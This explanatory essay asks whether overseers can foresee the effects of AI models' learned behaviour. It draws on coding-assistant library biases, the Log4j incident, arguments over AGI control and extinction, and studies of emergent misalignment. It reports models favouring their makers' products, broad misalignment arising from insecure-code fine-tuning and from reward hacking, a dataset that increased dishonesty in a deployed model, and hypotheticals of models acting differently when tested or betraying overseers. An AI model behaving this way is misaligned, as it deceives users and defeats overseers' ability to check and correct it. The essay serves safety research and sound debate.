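# Can a human overseer judge what a model's learned patterns will lead to?

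## What an overseer sets, what a model does, and what follows

Human oversight of an AI model means rating, approving, releasing or stopping what the model does. The overseer may be one programmer reading a suggestion on a screen, or a department deciding whether to sell a new version. Both work on the model, but oversight matters mostly because of what happens to the people and systems that the model's work reaches. Bridge builders and drug makers face the same gap between what they work on and its effects. AI models add another difficulty because nobody writes down their behaviour beforehand.

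### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and produces a guess at the next word or piece of a word. Repeating this many times produces a paragraph or a computer program. The parameters start out random, so the model's first output is random too. During training, a program compares each guess with the word that really came next in a document, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the guess, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a vast amount of text.

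Training produces many regularities in how a model responds. Each is a learned pattern, meaning that training produced it and no person wrote it. The people who train the model can read and overwrite every parameter, but a single parameter means almost nothing on its own. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parameters compute together.

In a second round of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters look at several answers to one request and mark which they like best. Ratings are slow and expensive, so engineers train another model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model's parameters to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. For code, they can also use automatic tests as a score. The overseer's judgement therefore reaches the model indirectly, through a reward model trained to imitate a sample of ratings.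 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system which learns faithfully from ratings learns those errors too. For example, a rater who slightly favours familiar-looking code passes that preference on to the model, even though no guideline mentions it.

An output is whatever the model emits: text, code, or a command to another program. An effect is a change in the world that an output brings about, directly or through other people and systems. Some notation keeps the two apart. Write θ for the parameters, *x* for the request, *y* for the output, *w* for the state of the world that the output lands in, and *e* for the effect. Leaving chance aside,

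*y* = *f*(θ, *x*) and *e* = *g*(*y*, *w*).

The overseer sets θ, can read *y*, and cares about *e*. The model's developer has *f* on a disk, but nobody has *g* or *w*, since *w* includes other companies' software, programmers' habits and criminals' plans.

People who ask whether a model is "predictable" or "safe" often combine three questions. The first is whether the overseer will foresee how the model behaves, which is about *f*. The second is whether the overseer will foresee what the behaviour causes, which is about *g* and *w*. The third is whether the result is good. Neither function determines this, and two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. For example, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) lists both benefits and drawbacks of coding models' habit of choosing well-known software. The benefits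 are quicker prototypes and easier interoperation, and the drawbacks are reduced diversity and security risks.

### One library, thousands of firms

Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves and instead reuse libraries, packages of ready-made code that the program then depends on. *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the software company Synopsys, which found that 96% of the commercial codebases it audited contained open-source code and that 77% of the audited code was open source.

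Suppose two libraries, A and B, do the same job equally well, and programmers left to themselves would choose each half the time. After training, a coding assistant picks A in 60% of cases. Every suggestion works, and every reviewer approves. After some years, thousands of firms depend on A. Then somebody finds a flaw in A that lets intruders in, and all those firms are vulnerable at once.

Half of the firms would have used A anyway, so the model's preference accounts only for the additional firms that use it. Their number grows if earlier choices reinforce later ones, as when code that uses A becomes training text for the next model. Twist and colleagues warn of such a cycle but did not measure it.

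During training, the overseer in this story sees error rates fall and scores rise. No parameter is labelled "prefers A". Counting how often each library occurs in the training text would give a hint, and Twist and colleagues name that frequency as one likely source of the preferences they measured, along with the later rounds of training. Their eight models, all now old, used the numerical library NumPy in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, but softer wordings gave similar preferences. Asking the model would not have helped much, because the libraries the models recommended in words were a weak guide to the ones they used in their code.

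Before release, the developer could give the assistant the same kind of request many times and count its choices. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) did this from outside with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and collected 810 responses. The model picked GitHub Actions for automated builds 55 times out of 55, and Stripe for payments 21 times out of 21. In other categories it had moved away from outside products. It wrote its own code in 21.4% of picks, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so last year's count is a poor guide to this year's model. Amplifying sells such benchmarks to software vendors and benefits if the subject looks important, but the counts are simple. A learned pattern like the preference for A is visible to anyone who thinks to look for it. But an assistant makes many kinds of choice, and somebody has to decide beforehand that libraries are worth counting.

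A reviewer at a single firm is less able than the developer to distinguish a model that favors one option 60% of the time from one that splits evenly. With *n* comparable suggestions, the standard error of the observed share is about √(0.25/*n*), or five percentage points at *n* = 100. A 60% share would then be only two standard errors from even, and one reviewer might see five such suggestions in a year. The developer, with 10,000 in its logs, would have a standard error of half a percentage point.

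Detecting favouritism also takes a baseline, because in real cases nobody knows the fair share. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models tied to a company that sells cloud or AI services (the "home company") with a baseline of three models that have no such tie. It used 20 programming scenarios where several companies' services would do. Six of the ten favoured their home company's services by a statistically significant margin, and the largest gap was 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, building a ten-file project step by step, the largest gap was 39.2 points. When the first file used the home company's service, later files with no technical need for it still used that company's services in up to 90.3% of cases. Some of that persistence may reflect the model's general preference, since the measure covers only projects that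 began with the home company.

The reviewer also does not always learn that there was a choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asks a tool for a login system and the tool adds a password library without mentioning it in its reply. The paper is a plan for an experiment, so how often this happens is still open. Tests do not help here either. In the invented case they pass because the code is fine, and *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents' decisions about libraries have security consequences that tests do not reveal.

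Nobody is responsible for tracking adoption across thousands of firms, and each firm knows its own software at best. Public download counts would show that use of A was growing, but not why. There is reason to doubt that the growth would be fast, though. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by AI agents and found that only 1.3% of them, roughly 350, added a new dependency. It also found that the agents used a surprisingly wide range of libraries. A preference for A would have few chances to affect existing projects, and most of its chances would come when somebody starts a new one.

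The last stage has already happened in a case that did not involve AI. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a feature from a community member in 2013 through their standard process, and it spread into thousands of applications. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported that the feature contained a serious vulnerability. No list of Log4j's users existed, so defenders first had to find out where they were using it, and one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response. Yet as far as the Board could tell from patchy data, attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. A flaw in a shared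 component exposes everyone who uses it at once, but how much harm follows depends on what attackers and defenders do.

### What "controlled" means for parameters, outputs and effects

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines one system as controlling another if the first can influence the second so as to reach the set of states the first wants. This definition fits a model's parameters, its behavior, and the effects of that behavior. It is useful mostly because anyone applying it must specify the set of wanted states, which differs across the three.

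An overseer can set each of a model's parameters to any value. This control is of little use by itself, because the overseer cannot tell which settings would produce the wanted behavior, which is treating A and B alike.

For outputs, the wanted set is those the overseer finds acceptable, and the overseer can have real control over them if someone can state the property they must have. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that stops coding agents from declaring outdated versions of libraries. With it, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs that involved an outdated version, and one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. A similar rule could make the invented assistant alternate between A and B, but the overseer would first have to know about the preference and think it worth a rule.

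When the aim is to control effects, the wanted set might be all the states of the world in which no single flaw lets intruders into thousands of firms at once. The system to influence now includes the firms, the volunteers who maintain A, and the intruders. Good control of outputs does not ensure good control of effects. In November 2021 the newest release of Log4j still had the flaw, so an agent that perfectly followed a rule to install the latest version would have installed the flaw every time. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that people who speak of control usually mean control of a system's outputs, and that this is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

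Safety engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method that treats an organisation and its machines as one control system and looks for ways that system can leave its safe bounds. They stress that each AI in the system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard, as in the library case, where the assistant never malfunctions.

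This differs from "loss of control" as the phrase is usually used in AI policy. Barrett and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses it only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Any firm in the example can switch the assistant off immediately, but Library A stays in its software. Brcic and Yampolskiy, in their strict sense, call a state catastrophic if there is no way back from it to the wanted set. The outcome here doesn't qualify because firms can repair or replace a library, though this may take them a long time. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

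Yudkowsky points out in the same MIRI essay that an AI's outputs pass through the real world, a "huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain", before they have their real consequences. He was writing about machines far more capable than a coding assistant, and he concluded that people cannot tell by inspecting such a machine's outputs whether the consequences will be good. That conclusion is a stronger claim and needs further argument. His point about outputs also holds for quite modest systems, and would hold for a human programmer who prefers library A, though one programmer does not write code for thousands of firms.

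### Why an effect goes unforeseen

An overseer can miss an effect because nobody could have foreseen it. In the example, no reviewer, however clever, could have predicted when somebody would find the flaw, or whether that person would report it or sell it. It might help to arrange things so that less depends on such predictions, or so that firms can repair the damage quickly.

Reviewers miss other effects that an expert would have foreseen. A software security specialist can recognize, without knowing anything about AI, that a component used by thousands of firms is a shared weak point, but the programmer who approved the suggestion was checking only whether the code ran. The remedy is to include the right expert in the review or have the reviewer ask the right question.

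The same harm can be foreseeable in general but not in its specifics. It was foreseeable that some flaw would one day hit all of A's users together, but not that this flaw would do so this year. Log4j is hard to classify. The Review Board noted that the volunteer community behind such software lacks the resources to have experts audit its code, which suggests that an audit might have caught the flaw. But the code was open for anyone to read, and eight years passed between the feature's acceptance and the engineer's report. Whether an expert could have foreseen the flaw depends a good deal on who the expert is and how many weeks they are paid to spend on the code.

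The model also predicts some effects that the overseer does not foresee. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard example. A model predicts what a security camera will show. Its internal workings take account of the fact that someone has tampered with the camera, but the predicted footage looks fine, and a person who sees only the footage approves. ARC puts "knows" in quotation marks, and the word need only mean that the information is in the model and shapes its predictions. In the library example, suppose the training text contained one obscure bug report describing the flaw in A. The assistant could then "know" of the flaw and still suggest A, because the raters rewarded code that ran and nobody rewarded a warning. The remedy here would be to get the information out of the model.

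Evidence from coding tools bears on this only indirectly. In Amplifying's tests, all 16 of the caches (temporary stores of data) that Claude Fable 5 wrote for itself came with a note naming the product that should replace them, so readers did get the model's information about the caches' limits. Twist and colleagues, however, found a mismatch between the libraries models recommended and the ones they used, so a model's recommendations do not necessarily determine what it does in its code. Neither result shows that a model had information about a harm that its overseer lacked.

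How common such cases are should depend on how much more the model knows than the overseer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher argued in late 2025 that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, and that they needed AI help with long records mainly because of the length. The researcher expects direct review to fail with systems that are smarter than their overseers, because the work of those systems may have faults too subtle for a person to catch. Even if people can still understand what a model is doing, as the reviewers in the library example understood every line they approved, that answers only the first of the three questions.

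## The argument that a model's effects cannot be controlled by inspecting it

Some writers hold that inspecting a system cannot show what its behaviour will cause, however well the inspector understands the system. Remmelt Ellen made this argument in messages to a friend in November 2022, which he then published, and he extended it in 2023. He credits the reasoning to Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer whose writing he edits. Ellen was criticising mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its parts, and which many safety researchers then considered one of their more promising lines of work.

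Remmelt's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a specific sense. *Limits to Control*, a wiki entry he last edited in July 2025, applies the term "fully autonomous AI" to any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions from its environment and maintains itself without humans or other organic life. The entry sets a low bar for safety, requiring only that the AI's operations leave the surroundings within the range of conditions people need to survive. No coding assistant is self-sufficient in this way, and in 2023 Remmelt put even GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in a grey area between narrow and general AI. But the early steps of his argument don't depend on self-sufficiency, so they also apply to the library example.

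Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Whether a system is safe depends on its effects in the world, including what other people and machines do with its outputs.
2. Keeping those effects within safe bounds takes a feedback loop, which detects conditions, models them, simulates what will follow, compares the result with a standard, and corrects.
3. Each step of the loop has limits that come from physics or from the nature of information, so better engineering cannot remove them.
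4. Inspecting a network's internals covers its computation, which is a tiny part of how the machine interacts with its surroundings.
5. No method of observing or simulating the surroundings can cover the rest.
6. So some effects will always escape control.
7. If people are to survive alongside a self-sufficient learning machine, someone or something must control it to a greater extent than is possible.
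8. Among the effects that escape, those that help the machine's parts to persist and multiply will accumulate, until people can no longer live on Earth.

Line 6 is the claim that control is incomplete, line 7 that it is insufficient, and line 8 that catastrophe is certain. Each claim needs its own premises, though readers who accept line 6 often feel pushed to accept the other two.

### The five-step loop

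Remmelt holds that any method of alignment has to work as a control loop, so a limit on control is also a limit on alignment. Even an AGI trying to stay within its makers' intentions would have to sense what its actions were doing and adjust them. The table pairs the limits he claimed in 2023 with the reasons he gave in 2022 for thinking mechanistic interpretability insufficient. The pairing is approximate because the 2022 list does not follow the five steps.

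| Step | Limit claimed in 2023 | Matching reasons from the 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors are local, and noise distorts signals on the way to them. | Monitoring a piece of code takes more code than the piece contains. Any fixed set of detectors misses many of the errors a complex system can make. Sensors have a smallest increment. |
| Model | The surroundings are more complex than the machine that models them, and the machine cannot model code it has yet to learn from future inputs. | Different internal arrangements can give the same results on the measured inputs. One piece can serve several functions. A piece can have side effects that only certain inputs bring out. |
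| Simulate | Effects may spread faster than a computer can simulate them, and small disturbances can grow. | Often the only way to learn what code will do is to run it. Computation is only part of what hardware does physically. Feedback can amplify changes too small to measure. |
| Compare | Somebody has to sort and weigh unlike effects, against a standard that people dispute. | At higher levels of abstraction, new kinds of error become harder to define. |
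| Correct | Correction takes time and acts locally, while effects spread widely. | Delay lets errors leave the safe range. No mechanism preserves alignment while the code and its surroundings keep changing. Correcting the faults that inspectors can detect selects for faults they cannot. |

The fourteenth reason is that AI components whose effects keep them in existence will tend to persist. This reason is about selection and doesn't fit any step of the loop. It appears again below as part of the case for catastrophe.

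Most of these limits are real, and every step in the library example runs into one, from finding out why use of A is growing to getting a repair into every copy. But the limits don't show that the loop is useless.

Remmelt adds that the gaps multiply from one step to the next. If each of the five steps handles 90% of the effects that matter, and the gaps are independent, one pass through the loop handles 0.9⁵ of them, or about 59%. But a control loop runs repeatedly. If each later pass has the same 59% chance of catching an effect that earlier passes missed, only about 1% of the effects remain after five passes. Repetition doesn't help with effects that the loop misses for the same reason each time, such as a change too small for any of its sensors. Log4j's flaw, which nobody reported for years, was closer to this case. So the multiplication matters only to the extent that the gaps persist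 from pass to pass, and Remmelt doesn't estimate how much they do.

Landry gave an earlier version of the loop in an email that Remmelt published with the messages. This version has six requirements: complete sensing, a workable model, predictability, a reference to compare with, a signal, and enough power over the AI to enforce the correction. Landry claims that none of the six can be met, even approximately, so he counts six partly independent arguments against alignment. He also raises a regress, since the system that corrects errors can make its own errors, which something must then correct.

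But the email doesn't specify how complete is complete enough, and the argument depends heavily on that. A thermostat has one sensor and can't predict when someone will open a window, yet it keeps a room within a degree or two of the set temperature. Feedback is useful because it makes up for poor prediction. It works when errors grow slowly compared with the speed of correction and the sensor measures what matters. Both conditions could fail for an AGI, but to show that they must fail, Landry and Remmelt would need to compare the speed of error growth with the speed of correction, and they don't.

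### What inspection leaves out

The argument in the 2022 messages rests mainly on two claims. One is that computation makes up only a tiny part of how a machine's internals interact with their surroundings. In the notation of the previous section, a researcher who worked out everything a network computes would know *f* but not *g* or *w*, or how the effects will change the network's later inputs. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, the write-up of a talk at MIT, similarly argues that an AGI will learn as it goes and move much of its thinking into its environment, so anyone reasoning about it needs a model of the environment too.

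The other claim is that no kind of inspection can supply what is missing. Remmelt considers ARC's hope of eliciting what a model "knows" and replies that inspecting internals cannot help, because a piece of code does not contain the history of effects that led to its selection. If a model's answers made it popular, and its popularity led its owner to run more copies, its parameters need not record this. The alternative is to inspect externals by observing and simulating the outside world. Remmelt says that any method anyone could build for this would be far too limited to detect harmful feedback loops over the long term, and he points to chaos theory and to limits on analysing programs in general.

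Remmelt's argument about externals is much the weaker of the two. It is nearly obvious that a model's parameters lack information about the market for libraries. His claim that nobody could gather enough of it elsewhere depends on how much is needed and how much is available, and in the library example a public download count would already provide some. The theorems he cites rule out methods that are perfect or that work in every case, but they don't by themselves establish how well an imperfect method does on the harms people most want to avoid.

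The friend made a similar point at the time. He summed up the feedback claim (outputs have effects nobody fully knows, the effects change the inputs, and the inputs change the model) and called it "pretty obvious and not yet a failure mode". Remmelt agreed that the summary was fair, and later added that the inputs can change the outputs even if the parameters stay fixed. He relies on the selection argument to show that the feedback leads to disaster.

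Remmelt concedes that interpretability helps with narrow AI. But he thinks it is worse than useless for AGI, because it would give engineers false confidence that they could detect harmful effects and would give company leaders a marketing tool. He calls this marketing "align-washing", after greenwashing by fossil-fuel companies.

When Remmelt published the messages, one commenter compared his argument to dismissing antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial, which wouldn't persuade anyone who thought bacterial infections were a major risk. Likewise, a method that misses some dangers can still deal with others. The nearest thing to a reply is Remmelt's earlier remark about false confidence, which is a claim about how engineers and managers behave. It could be true, just as doctors do prescribe antibiotics for viruses. But the risk of false confidence is a poor reason to stop inspecting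 models, though it is a reason to be careful about what an inspection can establish.

Another commenter objected that at least six of the fourteen reasons apply equally to every computer program, and that the effects in the world are what matter for any program with inputs and outputs. Programmers clearly understand some programs well enough for that understanding to be useful, so the commenter argued that the reasons don't show that neural networks are beyond understanding.

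Remmelt had earlier emailed his friend a list of ways networks differ from ordinary software. The parts of a network can interact in vastly more ways, and one part may have many functions. Human programmers did not write the code, so it lacks the conventions that help people read each other's programs. And an AGI would change the world that supplies its inputs, which could take it outside the conditions in which anyone had studied it. These are good reasons to expect networks to be harder to understand than ordinary software, perhaps much harder. But they are differences of degree, and most of them concern the computation itself, so they don't show that inspection cannot work in principle.

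But the objection doesn't refute the more modest point. Reading the code of ordinary software, including Log4j, doesn't reveal its effects in the world. Neural networks, as software, have the same problem.

### Coarse predictions

Peter Park, whose background is in biology and social science research, had reached a similar conclusion about interpretability in an essay that Remmelt recommended. Park compares an AGI in its environment with an ecosystem. For some complex systems, the most efficient way to find out what will happen is to let it happen. Park doesn't call it impossible to understand an AGI by studying its circuits one by one, but he warns that if AGI is such a system, this may take far more time and computing power than researchers will have. He cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from its neurons up, which he says failed for this reason.

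Park accepts that rougher predictions are possible. A physicist can state the temperature and pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, though they can predict little else about an animal so exactly. Rough models can stay accurate in new conditions if their basic assumptions are sound, but each answers only a narrow question. Park therefore prefers simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions an AGI can take, over plans that depend on understanding its internals in fine detail.

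A reader whom Park addresses as Erik agreed that nobody will predict an AGI's behaviour in detail, but thought this mattered less than Park supposed. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model was checking whether it was still in a training environment, and that it behaved very differently when they altered the result of the check. Erik thought this scenario was unrealistically optimistic, but that nothing in Park's argument ruled it out. He added that, unlike brain scientists, AI researchers can easily read any value in a network, watch the network throughout training, and build simpler networks for practice.

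Park answered that he was only somewhat pessimistic about coarse information, and that researchers would do better to find safe ways to experiment on AGI. Erik replied that experiments have trouble detecting deception in particular. To learn whether a model would betray its overseers if it had a real chance, testers must either give it that chance or fool it into thinking it has one.

Remmelt raised a different objection. He wrote that intentional harm and explicit deception are about the easiest dangers to detect. For inspection to be enough, a danger would have to be represented in the AI's own code and remain detectable after the inspection tool simplified that code, and the tool would have to catch it almost every time. The danger would also have to be free of chaotic effects and simpler than the tool, and the AI could not be rewriting its own code. Few long-term dangers would meet all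 these conditions, though few safety methods of any kind would meet such a strict standard. Erik and Remmelt can both be right, because Erik had asked only for useful evidence about some important dangers, while Remmelt was asking for protection against every route to extinction over decades or centuries.

The chess example offers only limited reassurance about effects, because a chess program acts on a board with fixed rules, where anyone who knows that it plays to win, and plays well, also knows the effect. A coding assistant with a mild preference for library A isn't pursuing any outcome that an inspector could identify. Coarse inspection is most useful when the system works towards the harm, and least useful when many individually harmless outputs add up to harm.

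### Substrate-needs convergence

The argument so far gives no reason to think that uncontrolled effects would be deadly, since they might be mostly trivial or cancel each other out. Landry's answer is substrate-needs convergence, the claim that evolutionary selection would push any AGI towards making the world unfit for people, whatever goals its makers gave it.

The argument starts from the fact that machine parts wear out. An AGI that needs no people must therefore make its own replacements and run the mines, chemical plants and factories needed to produce them. The parts will vary, since the machine keeps learning new code and producing new hardware. Some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help such parts last, work and multiply, and those variants will become more common. Remmelt compares this process to the evolution of feathers in dinosaurs, which also happened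 without any intention.

Remmelt argues for this much, and it is fairly plausible given that AGI is defined as self-sufficient. The need for replacement parts follows from that definition. The rest is natural selection, which operates wherever things vary, make copies that resemble them, and differ in how many copies survive. It is less clear how strong the selection would be. A machine that copies its code exactly and checks its hardware against a fixed design would produce much less variation than living things do. Remmelt replies that such checks work well for single bits and poorly for a whole machine economy, but he supports this mainly with questions.

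Remmelt next claims that machines need different conditions from people. His example is that chip makers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, while computation runs best at very low temperatures, and a human body survives neither. This shows that machines and people have different needs, but not that they cannot share a planet, and people already work a short distance from such furnaces. Remmelt concedes that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because engineers can control them locally. He says that innumerable other conditions would matter and would escape control, and elsewhere he mentions low oxygen, low water and toxic chemicals. He only asserts that the needs of machines and people mostly do not overlap, and that the machines' needs would come to determine conditions across the whole surface of the Earth.

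The last premise is that nothing could hold the process back. Remmelt supports it by citing the limits on the control loop and arguing that a safety mechanism which removes harmful variants leaves the undetectable ones to spread. He also says the mechanism is an evolutionary burden on the machines, so selection will remove it. Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Remmelt lists reasons why the process would be faster than biological evolution, such as faster reproduction and ready-made functions to build on, but he shows no calculation for the figure.

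Readers objected to these later premises on several grounds. One argued that a sufficiently intelligent, aligned AI would notice the danger and act to prevent it, if necessary by shutting down itself and all other AIs. Remmelt answered that this assumes the AI can track effects in a way he had just argued no AI could. But such an AI would only need to notice that air and water were becoming unfit for people, not track every effect. Sensors detect slow, large changes of that sort well.

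Another reader pointed out that machines could operate elsewhere in the solar system, and that societies resist tempting behaviour for generations, as India has by protecting cows. Remmelt replied that a population doesn't make decisions as a single agent, and that the machines that stayed on Earth would be enough to end civilisation. The reader concluded that Remmelt had described a plausible scenario and perhaps a practical impossibility, but had not shown a logical impossibility.

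Remmelt restated the argument in July 2025 in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. A reader who read it twice raised a more basic doubt. The reader argued that nobody knows what hardware such an AI would run on, how its makers would configure it, or where it would be, so it is hard to say how far an argument based on the needs of present hardware would apply.

A better-known argument also starts from natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine a claim by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that evolution will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. A popular essay with the same title argues that the danger of a superhuman computer depends on whether it evolved by natural selection, and warns readers against projecting their own evolved vices onto machines. That warning does not apply to Landry's version, which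 does not require selfish drives. It does, however, require selection to operate without people. As long as engineers and customers decide which models to copy, selection favours whatever they want or can be persuaded to want, which is a different and more familiar problem.

The argument also awkwardly combines the claim that people can predict little about AGI's effects with a prediction of extinction. The two are compatible, since one can be sure that a gas will fill a room without following a single molecule, and Remmelt acknowledges that Landry makes high-level predictions of this type. But the prediction of extinction then relies on a coarse model, which is credible only if its basic assumptions are sound, as Park describes. If coarse models can predict where such a system will end up, other people can also use them to look for designs with better outcomes.

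### How much control is enough

In 2023, Remmelt asked whether at least as much control is possible as is necessary. Most of the argument concerns how much control is possible, and the question of how much is necessary came up mainly in discussions of Will Petillo's work. *Limits to Control* lists five posts in which Petillo took up or restated the ideas between March 2024 and August 2025.

Petillo holds that even a superintelligence could not predict all the relevant consequences of its actions, any more than it could build a perpetual motion machine, and that its errors would grow with the scale of its actions. One reader agreed that some error was nearly inevitable but denied that errors had to build up. The reader argued that people already run many systems with very low failure rates, that a careful operator can work below full capacity and keep backups so that small errors cancel, and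 that more intelligence should make this easier. Petillo conceded that if errors are not large enough to start a runaway process, the rest of the argument fails.

He then gave two reasons to expect trouble anyway. First, an AI that shapes world events would be managing something much larger than any system people have managed safely. Second, people depend on the living world, so they suffer when a technology damages it and have reason to change course. An AI that did such damage would kill people but could keep operating. The second reason is probably the best support in this literature for thinking that control would fall short, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about prediction. Its weak point is that an AI with the right goals would also have reason to change course.

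Another participant in that thread brought up Boeing, one of whose aircraft lost a door panel in flight after two fatal crashes had already brought the company closer scrutiny. Small lapses on a factory floor had combined in a way that nobody was checking for. The case is good evidence that control stays incomplete even where people try hard. It is weak evidence that incomplete control must be insufficient, because aircraft are still among the safest ways to travel. Nobody could learn from extinction afterwards, as people can from a lost door panel, so preventing it requires more control, though neither side says how much more.

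A workshop on the subject was held at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. The announced participants included Yampolskiy, Landry and Anders Sandberg, whose talk on the theoretical limits to control was to be titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The organisers planned to publish summaries and a list of open questions, but their page, *Limits to Control Workshop*, has only a placeholder for them. Remmelt and Petillo published three posts in the weeks around and after the event, but these are not labelled as its results. The field hopes to prove impossibility theorems, but it has not yet published any theorem about AGI as it defines the term.

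Control over any machine that acts on the open world is therefore incomplete, as most critics readily accept, but it doesn't follow that control is insufficient. It might be insufficient for a self-sufficient AGI, but to establish this, someone would have to show how quickly the AGI's harmful effects would grow and how quickly people or machines could detect and reverse them. The claim that catastrophe is certain further assumes that machines' needs would take over the whole planet and that nothing could restrain them, and so far both are only assertions. It probably helps to stop looking for a single verdict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. An overseer can then ask which effects are escaping, how harmful they are, and whether anyone can still reverse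 them.

The flaws in the proof are not evidence that self-sufficient AGI is safe to build. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI is uncontrollable, puts the burden of proof on those who think it can be controlled. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved in principle, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend heavily on it. Engineers do build many things without such a proof, but they can usually test them and survive the failures. Remmelt told one of his critics that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He is right that the policy question doesn't need a theorem. Anyone deciding whether to build a machine that could outlast its overseers needs good evidence that it can be controlled well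 enough.

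## Predicting behaviour from training data and from a model's internals

An overseer may be able to predict how a model will behave without being sure what that behaviour will cause. Predicting the behaviour is a question about *f* in the notation used earlier. Developers have the training data and every parameter to help them answer it, but since early 2025 researchers have repeatedly found behaviours that the training data gave them little reason to expect. Most result from fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts a finished model, often with only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

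### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, mention a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world, neither of which appeared in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published their study. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, so they had not predicted it.

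In the controls described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so programming examples alone were not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not produce it either, so the flaws in the code don't explain the effect by themselves. The code's apparent purpose also matters. An auditor who searched only for security holes would have rated the educational dataset the same as the insecure code that did produce the effect.

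The best-known figure for the size of the effect is a misalignment rate of 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a larger test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models (whose parameters anyone can download) on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 unfinished sentences. When one sentence began with a betrayal of trust, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it by ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and each of those two has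 more than 200 billion parameters. If an overseer first tries a dataset on a small, cheap model, a harmless result might therefore not carry over to a large one.

In the models that became misaligned, the change came late. If the developer stopped at the last saved copy without significant misalignment, the model kept 93% of the coding skill on average. However, that copy came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step run, so early stopping works well only if the developer already knows to test for misalignment and keeps testing for it.

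Other replications are mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one in which open models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time and the educational control wasn't clean. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced most of a misaligned model's apparent recovery to a difference in answer length. The model had seemed to recover almost at once after a handful of good examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. The effect is real in some large models, but it is smaller and less consistent than the 20% figure suggests.

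Training can also cause broad misalignment without any harmful examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which it followed from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broad misalignment after reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company itself uses. Reinforcement learning makes the overseer's job harder because much of the data consists of the model's own attempts, which don't exist until training is under way. The overseer can still check the tasks and scoring rules beforehand for ways to cheat.

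*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a commercial product, Claude Opus 4.7. A business-skills dataset used to train the model looked like ordinary training material but turned out to increase dishonesty after deployment. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### A love of wolves, passed on in numbers

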